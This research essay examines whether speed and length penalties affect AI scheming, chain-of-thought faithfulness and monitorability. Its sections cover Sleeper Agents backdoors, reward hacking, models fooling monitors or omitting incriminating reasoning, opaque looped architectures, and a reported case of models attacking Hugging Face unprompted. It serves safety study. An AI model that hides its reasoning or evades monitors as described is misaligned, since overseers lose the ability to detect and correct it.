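The extra computation is easier to see in models that write out their reasoning, because they can spend more tokens on one answer than another. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models write more when a prompt tells them to lie, across nearly all the kinds of question tested. The models used some of the extra text to check that their chosen answer was false, and some to question the instruction, including whether it was a test. The paper also suggests that they needed more reasoning because lying went against their training to be honest and helpful. If so, part of the extra computation comes from honesty training rather than from lying itself, and a model without that disposition wouldn't need it.

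When models can choose whether to lie, more reasoning seems to make them more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models realistic moral dilemmas in which honesty had drawbacks of varying size, and reasoning consistently increased honesty across model sizes and in several model families. The models' written reasoning often predicted their final choices poorly, so the quality of their arguments can't fully explain the effect. Yuan and colleagues think that honest answers are more stable states of the network than deceptive ones, so writing more tokens of any kind tends to move the model toward honesty. The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed, since *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning reduces it but can also mask it.

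This weakens the case for time limits, because giving these models less time to think would probably make them more dishonest. But the models had no known long-term goal that their reasoning could serve, and honesty seems to have been their default. A schemer could just as well use extra thinking time to notice that playing along would serve its goals.

### Storing the conclusion

The main objection to this argument is that a deceiver may need to do the extra reasoning only once. In people, practice can reduce the extra time that lying takes. In *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?* (Hu, Chen and Fu, 2012), people pretended to be someone else by pressing "other" for their own name, birth date and hometown, and "self" for a stranger's. Sixteen of them then practiced 360 times, with instructions to speed up. Their lies had taken 109 milliseconds longer than their true answers, and after practice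 the difference was 16, too small to distinguish from zero. For another sixteen, who got the instructions but no practice, the difference fell from 112 milliseconds to 63.

These groups are small, and some studies find that practice helps less. Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, varied how often 42 people had to lie during training. Lying became harder for those who mostly told the truth than for those who mostly lied. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* notes conflicting results from other studies and describes the question as still hotly debated.

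Training can reduce the reasoning a neural network needs to deceive, as practice can for a person, because the weights retain what it learned even if the model carries no notes from one task to the next. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained language models to behave normally unless a certain cue appeared in the prompt. Some of these models wrote out reasoning about a hidden aim before they answered. The researchers removed the reasoning from those models' responses and trained other models on the remaining answers. The new models kept the behavior without writing out the reasoning.

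So a model can keep a behavior without spelling out the argument for it each time. The new models might still have done some equivalent reasoning inside a forward pass, but a stored rule of the form "if the cue appears, do this" is the simpler explanation.

*Sleeper Agents* can't show whether training would have found the behavior if no model had ever reasoned its way to it, because the researchers put the behavior into the training examples. Models trained on such examples without any written reasoning learned it too. Scheming, as Carlsmith describes it, would have to arise without examples. Training would reward good behavior, and the model itself would have to connect good behavior with its other goal. Until it had made and stored that connection, it would need the extra steps on every task.

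Suppose deceptive reasoning takes ten steps per task for the first 1% of training and one step per task after that. The average is only 1.09 steps, but gradient descent responds to the current penalty on computation, not to the average over the whole run. To make a difference, the penalty would have to be steep enough during that first 1%, when it applies to all ten steps. If developers added it later, the model would already have done the ten-step reasoning.

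The model could eliminate the ten steps either by losing its hidden goal or by keeping the goal and storing the conclusion. A time penalty favors both changes equally, so it might lead a scheming model to deceive with less computation instead of making it honest.

### Revising the ten-step estimate

Carlsmith assumed that deciding to play along takes ten of a network's 10,000 steps, or 0.1%. The response-time studies mostly measure the work of producing false answers, which a schemer in training doesn't do, so their 18% figure, equivalent to 1,800 steps, is weak support for a much higher estimate. The evidence on storage and on parallel computation lowers the estimate.

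In his more careful estimate, a schemer's simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters. The table shows how many parameters one step must be worth for the lost time to cancel that saving.

| Extra steps per task | Share of 10,000 steps | Break-even value of one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (reasons every time) | 0.1% | 5 parameters |
| 1 (reads a stored conclusion) | 0.01% | 50 parameters |
| 0 (runs alongside the task) | 0% | None is high enough |

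If the stored conclusion takes up 50 parameters, that cancels the entire saving and leaves the schemer no simpler than an honest model. Storing the conclusion could therefore remove most of both the speed argument and the simplicity argument.

For a model that is well into training, zero or one extra step seems a better guess than ten. Ten is still reasonable for the period before the model has stored anything, which is when a time penalty is most likely to work. The argument therefore concerns whether scheming starts, and provides little evidence about whether it would last.

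Carlsmith suggests that a schemer might do its task a little worse than a model that cares about the task directly. He imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he wants the money at the end. He would bet that the first stacks better, because that person's tastes and habits are all about bricks. Carlsmith calls this argument speculative and gives it little weight. A schemer could presumably learn the same habits.

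Checking whether the moment to act has come more clearly requires extra computation. Carlsmith notes that a model may have to repeat this check, because the answer depends on its situation. The models in *Sleeper Agents* avoided the problem only because the researchers had chosen a fixed cue for them. A schemer with a fixed cue of its own would need little computation for the check, but it would miss every opportunity that didn't contain the cue. One that judged each situation individually would need more computation the more its overseers varied their tests. Carlsmith's ten steps don't include this check, which probably takes more computation than the decision to play along.

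## What penalties on length do to written reasoning

Some developers penalize the length of a model's written reasoning to save computation. A model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Halving the length cuts the comparisons to about a quarter. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, add that shorter reasoning reduces users' waiting time and carbon emissions. Models can write far more than a question requires. When Arora and Zanette asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model "How much is 1+1?", it wrote more than a page before it answered.

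A length penalty is also the closest current practice to Colognese's average-case speed prior, since it favors models that do the same tasks with less computation. Its effect on safety depends on whether the model drops useless steps or stops writing down something that still affects its answer.

### How the penalty works

Arora and Zanette have the model answer each math problem several times, and give each answer the reward

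R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answer's standardized length, z, is how many standard deviations its length is above the average for correct answers to the same problem. The function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model gives two correct answers to a problem, one of 500 tokens and one of 900. Their average length is 700 and the standard deviation is 200. With α = 0.4, the rewards are:

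| Answer | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | −1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Correct, 900 tokens | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, any length | – | – | 0 |

A correct answer's reward stays above 0.6 however long the answer is, so it is always higher than a wrong answer's. Because the formula compares an answer only with others to the same problem, it doesn't penalize a model for writing more on hard problems than on easy ones.

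Training then compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. If the two correct answers are the only ones, the short one's reward is 0.18 above the other's and the long one's is 0.18 below, so training makes the long one less likely. If there is also a wrong answer, both correct answers have above-average rewards, by 0.54 for the short one and 0.26 for the long one. The penalty therefore discourages long answers mostly on problems the model already gets right.

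This may partly explain why the savings were largest on easy problems. The 7-billion-parameter model used up to 65% fewer tokens on grade-school problems, 37% fewer on a harder set and 16% fewer on competition problems. Its accuracy fell by 1.7, 2.2 and 3.3 percentage points, respectively. Training took only 100 steps. The developers of Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, report using a similar penalty.

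Small details of the formula matter a great deal. Many training methods divide the differences in reward by their standard deviation. In the example with two correct answers, this turns 0.18 and −0.18 into 1 and −1, as it would even if α were 0.01. So when all the answers are correct, the strength of the penalty makes no difference. When Arora and Zanette tried this, the answers shrank too quickly and accuracy dropped sharply.

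A simpler penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token, whether or not the answer is correct. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a penalty of 0.005 per token on a model with about a billion parameters. After 50 steps, the model's answers to grade-school problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the penalty fell by more than the accuracy did.

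Some shortening can make a model more accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several ways of controlling length and finds that, in both math and programming, accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. At longer lengths, a model's most common answer keeps improving, but its individual answers vary more.

Arora and Zanette also prove that, under idealized conditions, the model with the highest reward always gives the shortest correct response. The proof assumes that the model can learn to give any response to any problem. The shortest correct response is usually just the answer, but real models keep some reasoning because they need it to find the answer. The reward doesn't encourage them to keep more than that.

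### Short, illegible and unfaithful text

A chain of thought can be short without being hard to read, and easy to read without being true. Researchers measure several properties that are easy to confuse:

| Property | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Length | How many tokens does the text have? |
| Legibility | Can a person follow it? |
| Coverage | Does it contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer? |
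| Faithfulness | Does it state what in fact drove the answer? |
| Monitorability | Can an observer use it to predict or detect some property of the model's behavior? |

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) give an example of reasoning that is legible but unfaithful, meaning that it is easy to follow but doesn't lead to the model's answer. They trained a model on hard math problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number, while a second model read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. One problem asked how much of a small snowball remains after a larger one has half melted. The model reasoned in ordinary sentences that half remains, and then answered −50.

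Written reasoning can be incomplete even when training doesn't penalize the text. In a programming task that allowed cheating, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing the visible tests. A language model judge later scored the model's reasoning 4 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.81 out of 4 for coverage.

Conversely, text can be short and faithful. Khullar and Panda argue in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently* that long reasoning full of changes of mind doesn't faithfully represent the minimal computation a task requires, and that it can be compressed. If a model has the answer after 200 tokens and then writes 800 more tokens of checks that don't affect it, cutting those 800 removes nothing that contributed to the answer.

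### The dispute over faithfulness

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint's influence.

Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Models trained with a length penalty used those words less often, so by this measure the penalty made the models less faithful.

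In 2026, two researchers reached the opposite conclusion. They applied the same kind of penalty to Qwen3-4B and to an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, and also tested the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. They had a language model judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer, rather than searching for words. On 5,000 general-knowledge questions, faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger, and models that had shortened their reasoning more on math problems were more faithful about hints.

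The two definitions give different results when a model writes "the professor says C, but I should work this out myself" and then answers C. A search for "professor" counts this as faithful, while the judge counts it as unfaithful because the model claims not to rely on the hint. As a made-up example, suppose that out of 100 switched answers, 60 mention the hint before training and 20 of those admit relying on it. After training, 45 mention it and 30 of those admit relying on it. Faithfulness has fallen from 60% to 45% by the first definition and risen from 20% to 30% by the second.

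To check that the definition made the difference, the two researchers went back to the earlier one and reproduced the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one of the trained models. They first had to try the hint in several places, because faithfulness rates changed considerably depending on whether it came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. In their main tests they put it in the middle of the question, where it changed the most answers.

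The stricter definition is closer to what faithfulness means, since a model that denies using a hint it did use gives a false account. But an overseer may care more about the looser one, because seeing the word "professor" at least tells them there was a hint to look into, even if the model denies relying on it. A length penalty could therefore make models more candid about hints overall and still leave overseers with fewer clues.

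Shorter answers were more faithful even before the extra training, so the penalty might have raised faithfulness just by making the model produce more of its short, faithful answers. To test this, the researchers calculated how faithful Qwen3-4B would have been if only the lengths of its answers had changed. For the model with the strongest penalty, the change in lengths left about 59% of the rise in faithfulness unexplained. Length therefore can't account for the whole rise, and the calculation doesn't prove that length caused the other 41%.

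They also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had influenced them, wording the question two ways so that admitting it meant answering "yes" to one version and "no" to the other. If their reasoning had mentioned the hint, models trained with the penalty admitted its influence more often. This was still true when the reasoning they were given had been written by the original model.

Nobody has a good explanation for the rise. One possibility is that openly taking the professor's word uses fewer tokens than constructing an independent argument for the same answer. The rates cover only questions where the hint changed the answer, and the penalty may have altered which questions those were. The models were also small. Reasoning was most faithful at a moderate length, so further cuts might reverse the trend.

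### Shortcuts and short refusals

The same experiments included tests for side effects. In one task, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained just one, "independant". The original model usually went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, it had considered whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. With 100 attempts per model, the difference could be due to chance, but that isn't likely.

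The model chose its method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as its wording. When prompted to work step by step, it went back to checking every word, so it had kept the more careful method but used it less often. Earlier arguments about speed predicted this kind of change, from a thorough procedure to a quicker, less reliable one.

Another task was to move one function out of a larger piece of code and return the whole program. With the penalty, the model made the change correctly but often left out the functions that came after it, which only needed copying. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later function also needed editing, the model included that function and performance recovered. Although the penalty made models more open about hints, the reasoning here never mentioned the decision to leave code out, so a language model that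 read it couldn't predict the omission.

On 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception, all three models tested also gave curt refusals more often and explained their refusals less often. The total number of refusals changed slightly, up in some models and down in others. The penalty counted tokens in the final answer as well as the reasoning, which may be why it affected refusals and copied code. A developer could avoid some of these effects by counting only the reasoning tokens. In 100 ordinary conversations, the researchers saw no clear change in made-up facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information.

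### Why longer reasoning is easier to monitor

The hint test covers one narrow kind of influence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses 24 test environments, including programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating and cases where a user's opinion might sway it. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and tries to detect the behavior being tested.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these tests, score the result as

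share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.86. One that flags work by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. A monitor can score well if the reasoning reveals enough to detect the behavior, even if it doesn't reveal everything that drove the answer.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors did quite badly when the reasoning was short or when they saw only the model's actions. Guan and colleagues name length penalties as one reason to expect monitorability to decline.

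OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasons at length can match a large one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. A large network can do more of its reasoning inside each forward pass, so it needs to write less of it down. Using the small model takes more total computation and may slightly reduce performance, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The company trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

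These results may not contradict the rise in faithfulness under a length penalty, because the two experiments changed different things. OpenAI varied how much effort a model put into each answer, without retraining it to be brief. A model on a low effort setting may leave out steps it would otherwise write, while training under a length penalty teaches new habits, which might include getting to the point and naming the hint. OpenAI's tests also cover many behaviors unrelated to hints. The ideal experiment on length penalties would run OpenAI's whole set of tests on the same model before and after training with one.

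*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer texts during training may reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improves performance. It also finds that reasoning on harder tasks is consistently less monitorable. Hard tasks usually need longer reasoning, so a long text can be a sign that the reasoning is difficult to follow.

To save compute, a developer could keep everyday reasoning short and ask for longer explanations only in suspicious cases, provided the model still reveals what it left out. OpenAI had models answer a follow-up question, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning the models wrote before replying. This improved detection, especially when the original reasoning was short. The replies helped less, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

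### Whether reasoning becomes illegible

A token penalty might also lead a model to develop a private shorthand. If one strange symbol could stand for a sentence, using it would save tokens, and the reward wouldn't penalize the model for writing something people can't read. Reasoning models do sometimes produce unreadable text, and *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* mentions that GPT-5 has written gibberish in its chain of thought. Such text could be a code, or it could be a side effect of training that plays no part in the reasoning, in which case a monitor loses little by ignoring it. Guan and colleagues point out that if the text hides information a monitor needs, their score should fall.

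So far, leaving out parts of their reasoning seems much easier for models than writing it in a code people can't read. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a small model that never learned to reason in a way that was both unreadable and useful, even though training rewarded this.

Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while making a monitor expect a wrong answer. The model learned to skip steps in its text and work them out inside the forward pass. Its responses shrank from about 150 tokens to 100, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60% because it often got the hidden steps wrong. In one run with a modified reward and monitor, a model instead developed text that the monitor couldn't decode, but its accuracy suffered badly. A 7-billion-parameter model fooled the monitor almost completely under the original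 setup, so the loss of accuracy may not protect overseers for long.

In that experiment, the model wrote less because it had an incentive to mislead the monitor, not because of a length penalty. This is a reason to be cautious about using length to judge a model's honesty, since a model may write less because it is efficient or because it is hiding something.

### Restoring what compression removed

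Anwar and colleagues also tested a length penalty directly by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on graduate-level science questions. The penalty applied only to correct answers. They then tried to restore what the reasoning had lost.

Their repair method rewards reasoning that makes a difference to the model's own answer. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought. The reward is roughly

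log (probability of the answer given its own reasoning) − log (average probability of that answer across all the chains of thought)

Suppose a model gives answer C a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning, but only 0.5 on average across the chains of thought for the same question. The reward is then log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If C has a probability of 0.9 whichever chain of thought comes before it, the reward is zero, because that reasoning made no difference. The method doesn't need anyone to label the reasoning as honest or dishonest. A second term, with strength β, discourages the model from changing its answers.

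A language model rated the reasoning on 198 test questions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Median tokens | Accuracy | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 886 | 45% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| After the length penalty | 256 | 46% | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Repaired, β = 0.05 | 341 | 47% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Repaired, β = 0.01 | 598 | 46% | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The penalty cut the median length of the text by 71% but coverage by only 17%, and it hardly affected legibility or accuracy. The model still wrote readable sentences rather than a private shorthand, but it left out some of the steps a reader would need. Much of the original text must have added little, since coverage fell much less than length.

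The model needed more tokens to restore the missing steps. With the weaker restraint on its answers, it recovered four fifths of its lost coverage but more than doubled its median length, though it still wrote 32% less than the original. With the stronger restraint, it recovered just under half of the lost coverage and stayed 61% shorter than the original. Anwar and colleagues think this hints at a basic conflict between efficient reasoning and reasoning that others can monitor.

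Coverage is only a judge's opinion of how complete the reasoning is, though, and these questions didn't tempt the model to misbehave. The experiment doesn't measure how many deceptive answers a monitor would have missed after compression or caught after the repair.

The conflict may also depend on what the extra text is about. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-32B and evaluated it on pairs of prompts, one containing clues that it was a test and the other realistic. With the strongest restraint on the model's answers, its average reasoning length fell from 553 tokens to 374, but the share of reasoning traces that said outright that the model was being tested rose from 11.8% to 28.1% across both kinds of prompt. This result comes from a single training run, and the extra training may have made the model more suspicious of tests instead of more open about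 suspicions it already had. Still, a model can disclose something important in a few words, such as "this looks like a test", though an ordinary length penalty gives it no reason to include them.

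## What cheaper hidden reasoning does to transparency

A length penalty makes a model write less. A model can also save tokens by doing more of its reasoning inside the network, where people can't read it directly. Developers can make this possible by training a better base model, which can do more reasoning in a single forward pass. They can also build a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token, or let the model pass its internal state to the next step instead of a word.

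In an ordinary transformer, a result computed in the last layer can reach the first layer only through a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any long enough chain of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point. People might still fail to understand that text, but models tend to use words roughly as people do because they learn from human writing.

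The argument depends on how many steps a model can take before it has to write something down.

### More work in a single pass

A base model is a network that has been trained to predict text but not yet trained further, for example in reasoning. Perplexity measures how well it predicts, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can later do more without writing out their reasoning. Developers mainly want lower perplexity from a base model, so they can end up with more hidden reasoning without trying to.

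Ordinary transformers can also learn to hide quite long computations. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) describes models that work out a multi-step result entirely inside the network while writing reasoning that reads like a valid justification. These models performed at least five times as many hidden steps as those in an earlier study. The researchers trained them specifically to do this, so the result shows what such networks can do but provides little evidence of how often they do it.

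### Inside a looped transformer

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It produces each token in four stages:

1. Two layers, the "prelude", turn the input text into a set of internal numbers, e.
2. The model fills a working state, s₀, with random numbers.
3. A block of four layers, R, reads both e and the current state and produces a new state. The model repeats this r times, so that sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).
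4. Two more layers, the "coda", turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The model has eight layers of weights, but with 32 rounds the input goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The repeated block contains about 1.5 billion weights. If each of the 32 rounds had its own weights, the rounds would need 48 billion, and the whole network would have about 50 billion.

The block receives e in every round because otherwise the process would be unstable and its result would depend only on where it started. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which has to use the data at every step. During training they varied the number of rounds at random around an average of 32 so that the model would work with different numbers. To save memory, they adjusted the block's weights using only the last eight rounds. The trained model could use more rounds on harder questions.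 Its answers to easier science questions stopped improving after a few rounds, while its answers to grade-school math problems benefited from more.

Looping reduces the number of weights a model needs and can reduce the number of tokens it writes, but it doesn't reduce the computation in each pass. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every extra round is another full pass through the block, which makes users wait longer, and that in standard implementations the memory for earlier tokens also grows with the number of rounds. A looped model therefore has a short description but runs slowly, the opposite of what a speed prior favors. Geiping and colleagues hoped that few weights and many steps would push the model to learn general methods instead of memorizing.

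The repeated weights don't seem to hurt performance much on some tasks. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites work in which a shallow looped network nearly matched an ordinary network of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning.

With continuous states, the model feeds its final internal state from each pass straight into the next instead of choosing a token, so there is no text to read. The state can also carry far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, while a state of 5,280 numbers, the width of Geiping's model, has room for about 84,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

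### Counting the steps that nobody can read

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes comparing these designs by their opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret, such as a written token.

To count the steps, they treat the network as a circuit of simple gates, such as ones that add or multiply two numbers or apply a function to one. Gates that run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. A layer that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a ReLU takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

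Formally, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, provided the circuit isn't enormous. Without that condition, a giant lookup table could make a long computation count as a shallow one. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit in general, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on the depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound.

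Loops matter much more. If an ordinary model has L layers and a looped one runs k of them r times, the longest hidden path grows from L layers to

L + k × (r − 1)

To turn layers into steps, one can use a formula from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, who work at the nonprofit Redwood Research. They count gates slightly differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. In an ordinary transformer, each layer takes roughly

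4 × log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17

steps. With a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, that is 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps per layer. The table applies this to a made-up model with 60 layers.

| Design | Layers on the longest hidden path | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with any number of written tokens | 60 | 4,920 |
| 20 of the 60 layers run 4 times | 120 | 9,840 |
| 20 of the 60 layers run 32 times | 680 | 55,760 |
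| 1,000 continuous states in place of words | 60,000 | 4,920,000 |

The ordinary model can reason at any length without increasing its hidden depth, because each token it writes interrupts the hidden computation. A looped model with four rounds is no deeper than an ordinary model with 120 layers, and there is no obvious reason it should be harder to monitor. With 32 rounds, it would be more than three times as deep as any open model that writes out its reasoning. Redwood Research puts the maximum depth of those models at 17,000.

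Other ways of saving computation may reduce hidden depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic method to calculate a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 11 billion parameters per token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They measured the mixture-of-experts model on much shorter texts, but by their formula the difference in length accounts for only about 130 steps of the gap.

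A developer can calculate the measure before training a model, which is an important practical advantage. But it counts the steps a network could take, and the evidence on spare layers suggested that a network may not make much use of them. Redwood Research acknowledges that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high score because of long chains of very small calculations, and considers this a flaw in the definition. The score also doesn't account for length penalties and reinforcement learning, even if they make the written reasoning impossible to follow.

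### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called looping, in its new model GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the technique applies to only part of the network, and that in some studies looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Those figures aren't measurements of Astra. Each round of looping takes as much arithmetic as the last, so savings that large would have to come from using a smaller network or writing fewer tokens.

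Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Gizmodo reported. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design potentially reckless. He pointed out that reading chains of thought had been one of the few ways to work out what happened in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own.

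Several critics were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused, though he didn't deny that Astra used the technique. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring written reasoning was fragile and getting harder, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture. TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the dispute had signed the 2025 position paper on monitoring chains of thought.

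If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is nothing like the 32-round design in the table. But GPT-4 was released in 2023, and the figure doesn't show how Astra compares with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was somewhat shallower than GPT-4 and Astra is somewhat deeper, Astra could have well over twice Sol's depth. Redwood Research says that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

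OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that don't take much reasoning.

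Astra also behaved better than Sol in other tests. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. This is probably good news, but it would be more reassuring if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol.

### Separating efficiency from capability

We can't tell from Astra's system card why it was harder to monitor than Sol, because Astra is also more capable, was trained differently, and may have an architecture that allows more hidden steps. Shorter outputs alone don't seem to explain the difference. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths. If shorter outputs were the only cause, the gap should have disappeared when both models wrote the same amount.

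In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It examined two rough indicators of how hard a model will be to monitor: what the model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the content of its reasoning when asked to. Lower perplexity in the base model and some changes in architecture improved what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over the content of their reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers make them more intelligent.

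This partly supports both sides. Better prediction is enough to increase hidden reasoning, so the problem would exist without loops, as Pachocki said in September, but architecture also contributes. Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In one test, models had to answer math problems without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), the model Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition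 student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model AISI had tested got beyond problems estimated to take about 6 minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, though this was still difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The same article reports that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than earlier versions, so the decline extends beyond OpenAI. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior would take a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

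Guan and colleagues found that small models reasoning at length are easier to monitor than equally able large ones. This is still the best evidence that saving computation reduces transparency, apart from any gain in ability. A similar test for loops would compare a looped and an unlooped model with the same data, ability and depth. If the two were equally easy to monitor, it would make sense to regulate depth, whether it came from loops or extra layers.

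A more capable model can leave out more of its written reasoning, and pressure to use fewer tokens makes it more likely to do so. Suppose a problem would take a student 20 minutes. A model that can solve only 6-minute problems without writing anything down has to write out some of the steps, however expensive tokens are. A model that can solve 40-minute problems that way may not need to write any steps, though it might still do so because it learned from people who show their working. A length penalty would then remove the steps without reducing accuracy.

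### Reading the hidden states

Researchers may be able to recover some of what the text leaves out by reading a network's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one particular thing. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether probing works as well for continuous states as for written reasoning.

The researchers used versions of a language model with a billion parameters. One version wrote its reasoning, and two replaced it with a few continuous states. The first of those two, CODI, learned by imitating its own written reasoning. The second, SIM-CoT, also had a decoder that learned to turn each state back into the matching written step. As in the tests of faithfulness, the researchers added a hint to each question, then tested whether a monitor could detect when the hint had changed the model's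 answer. The hints were correct; with wrong ones, the monitor could have done well just by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

The table shows scores for probes that read the network's activity at the answer, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores for familiar questions were calculated by adding the reported drops to the scores for new questions.

| Form of reasoning | Math, familiar | Math, new source | General questions, familiar | General questions, new source |
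|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Continuous (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Continuous (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Hiding the reasoning made almost no difference to the probe's performance on math. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the network's internals than on whether the model reasons in words. However, the probe for SIM-CoT was barely better than guessing on general questions from a new source.

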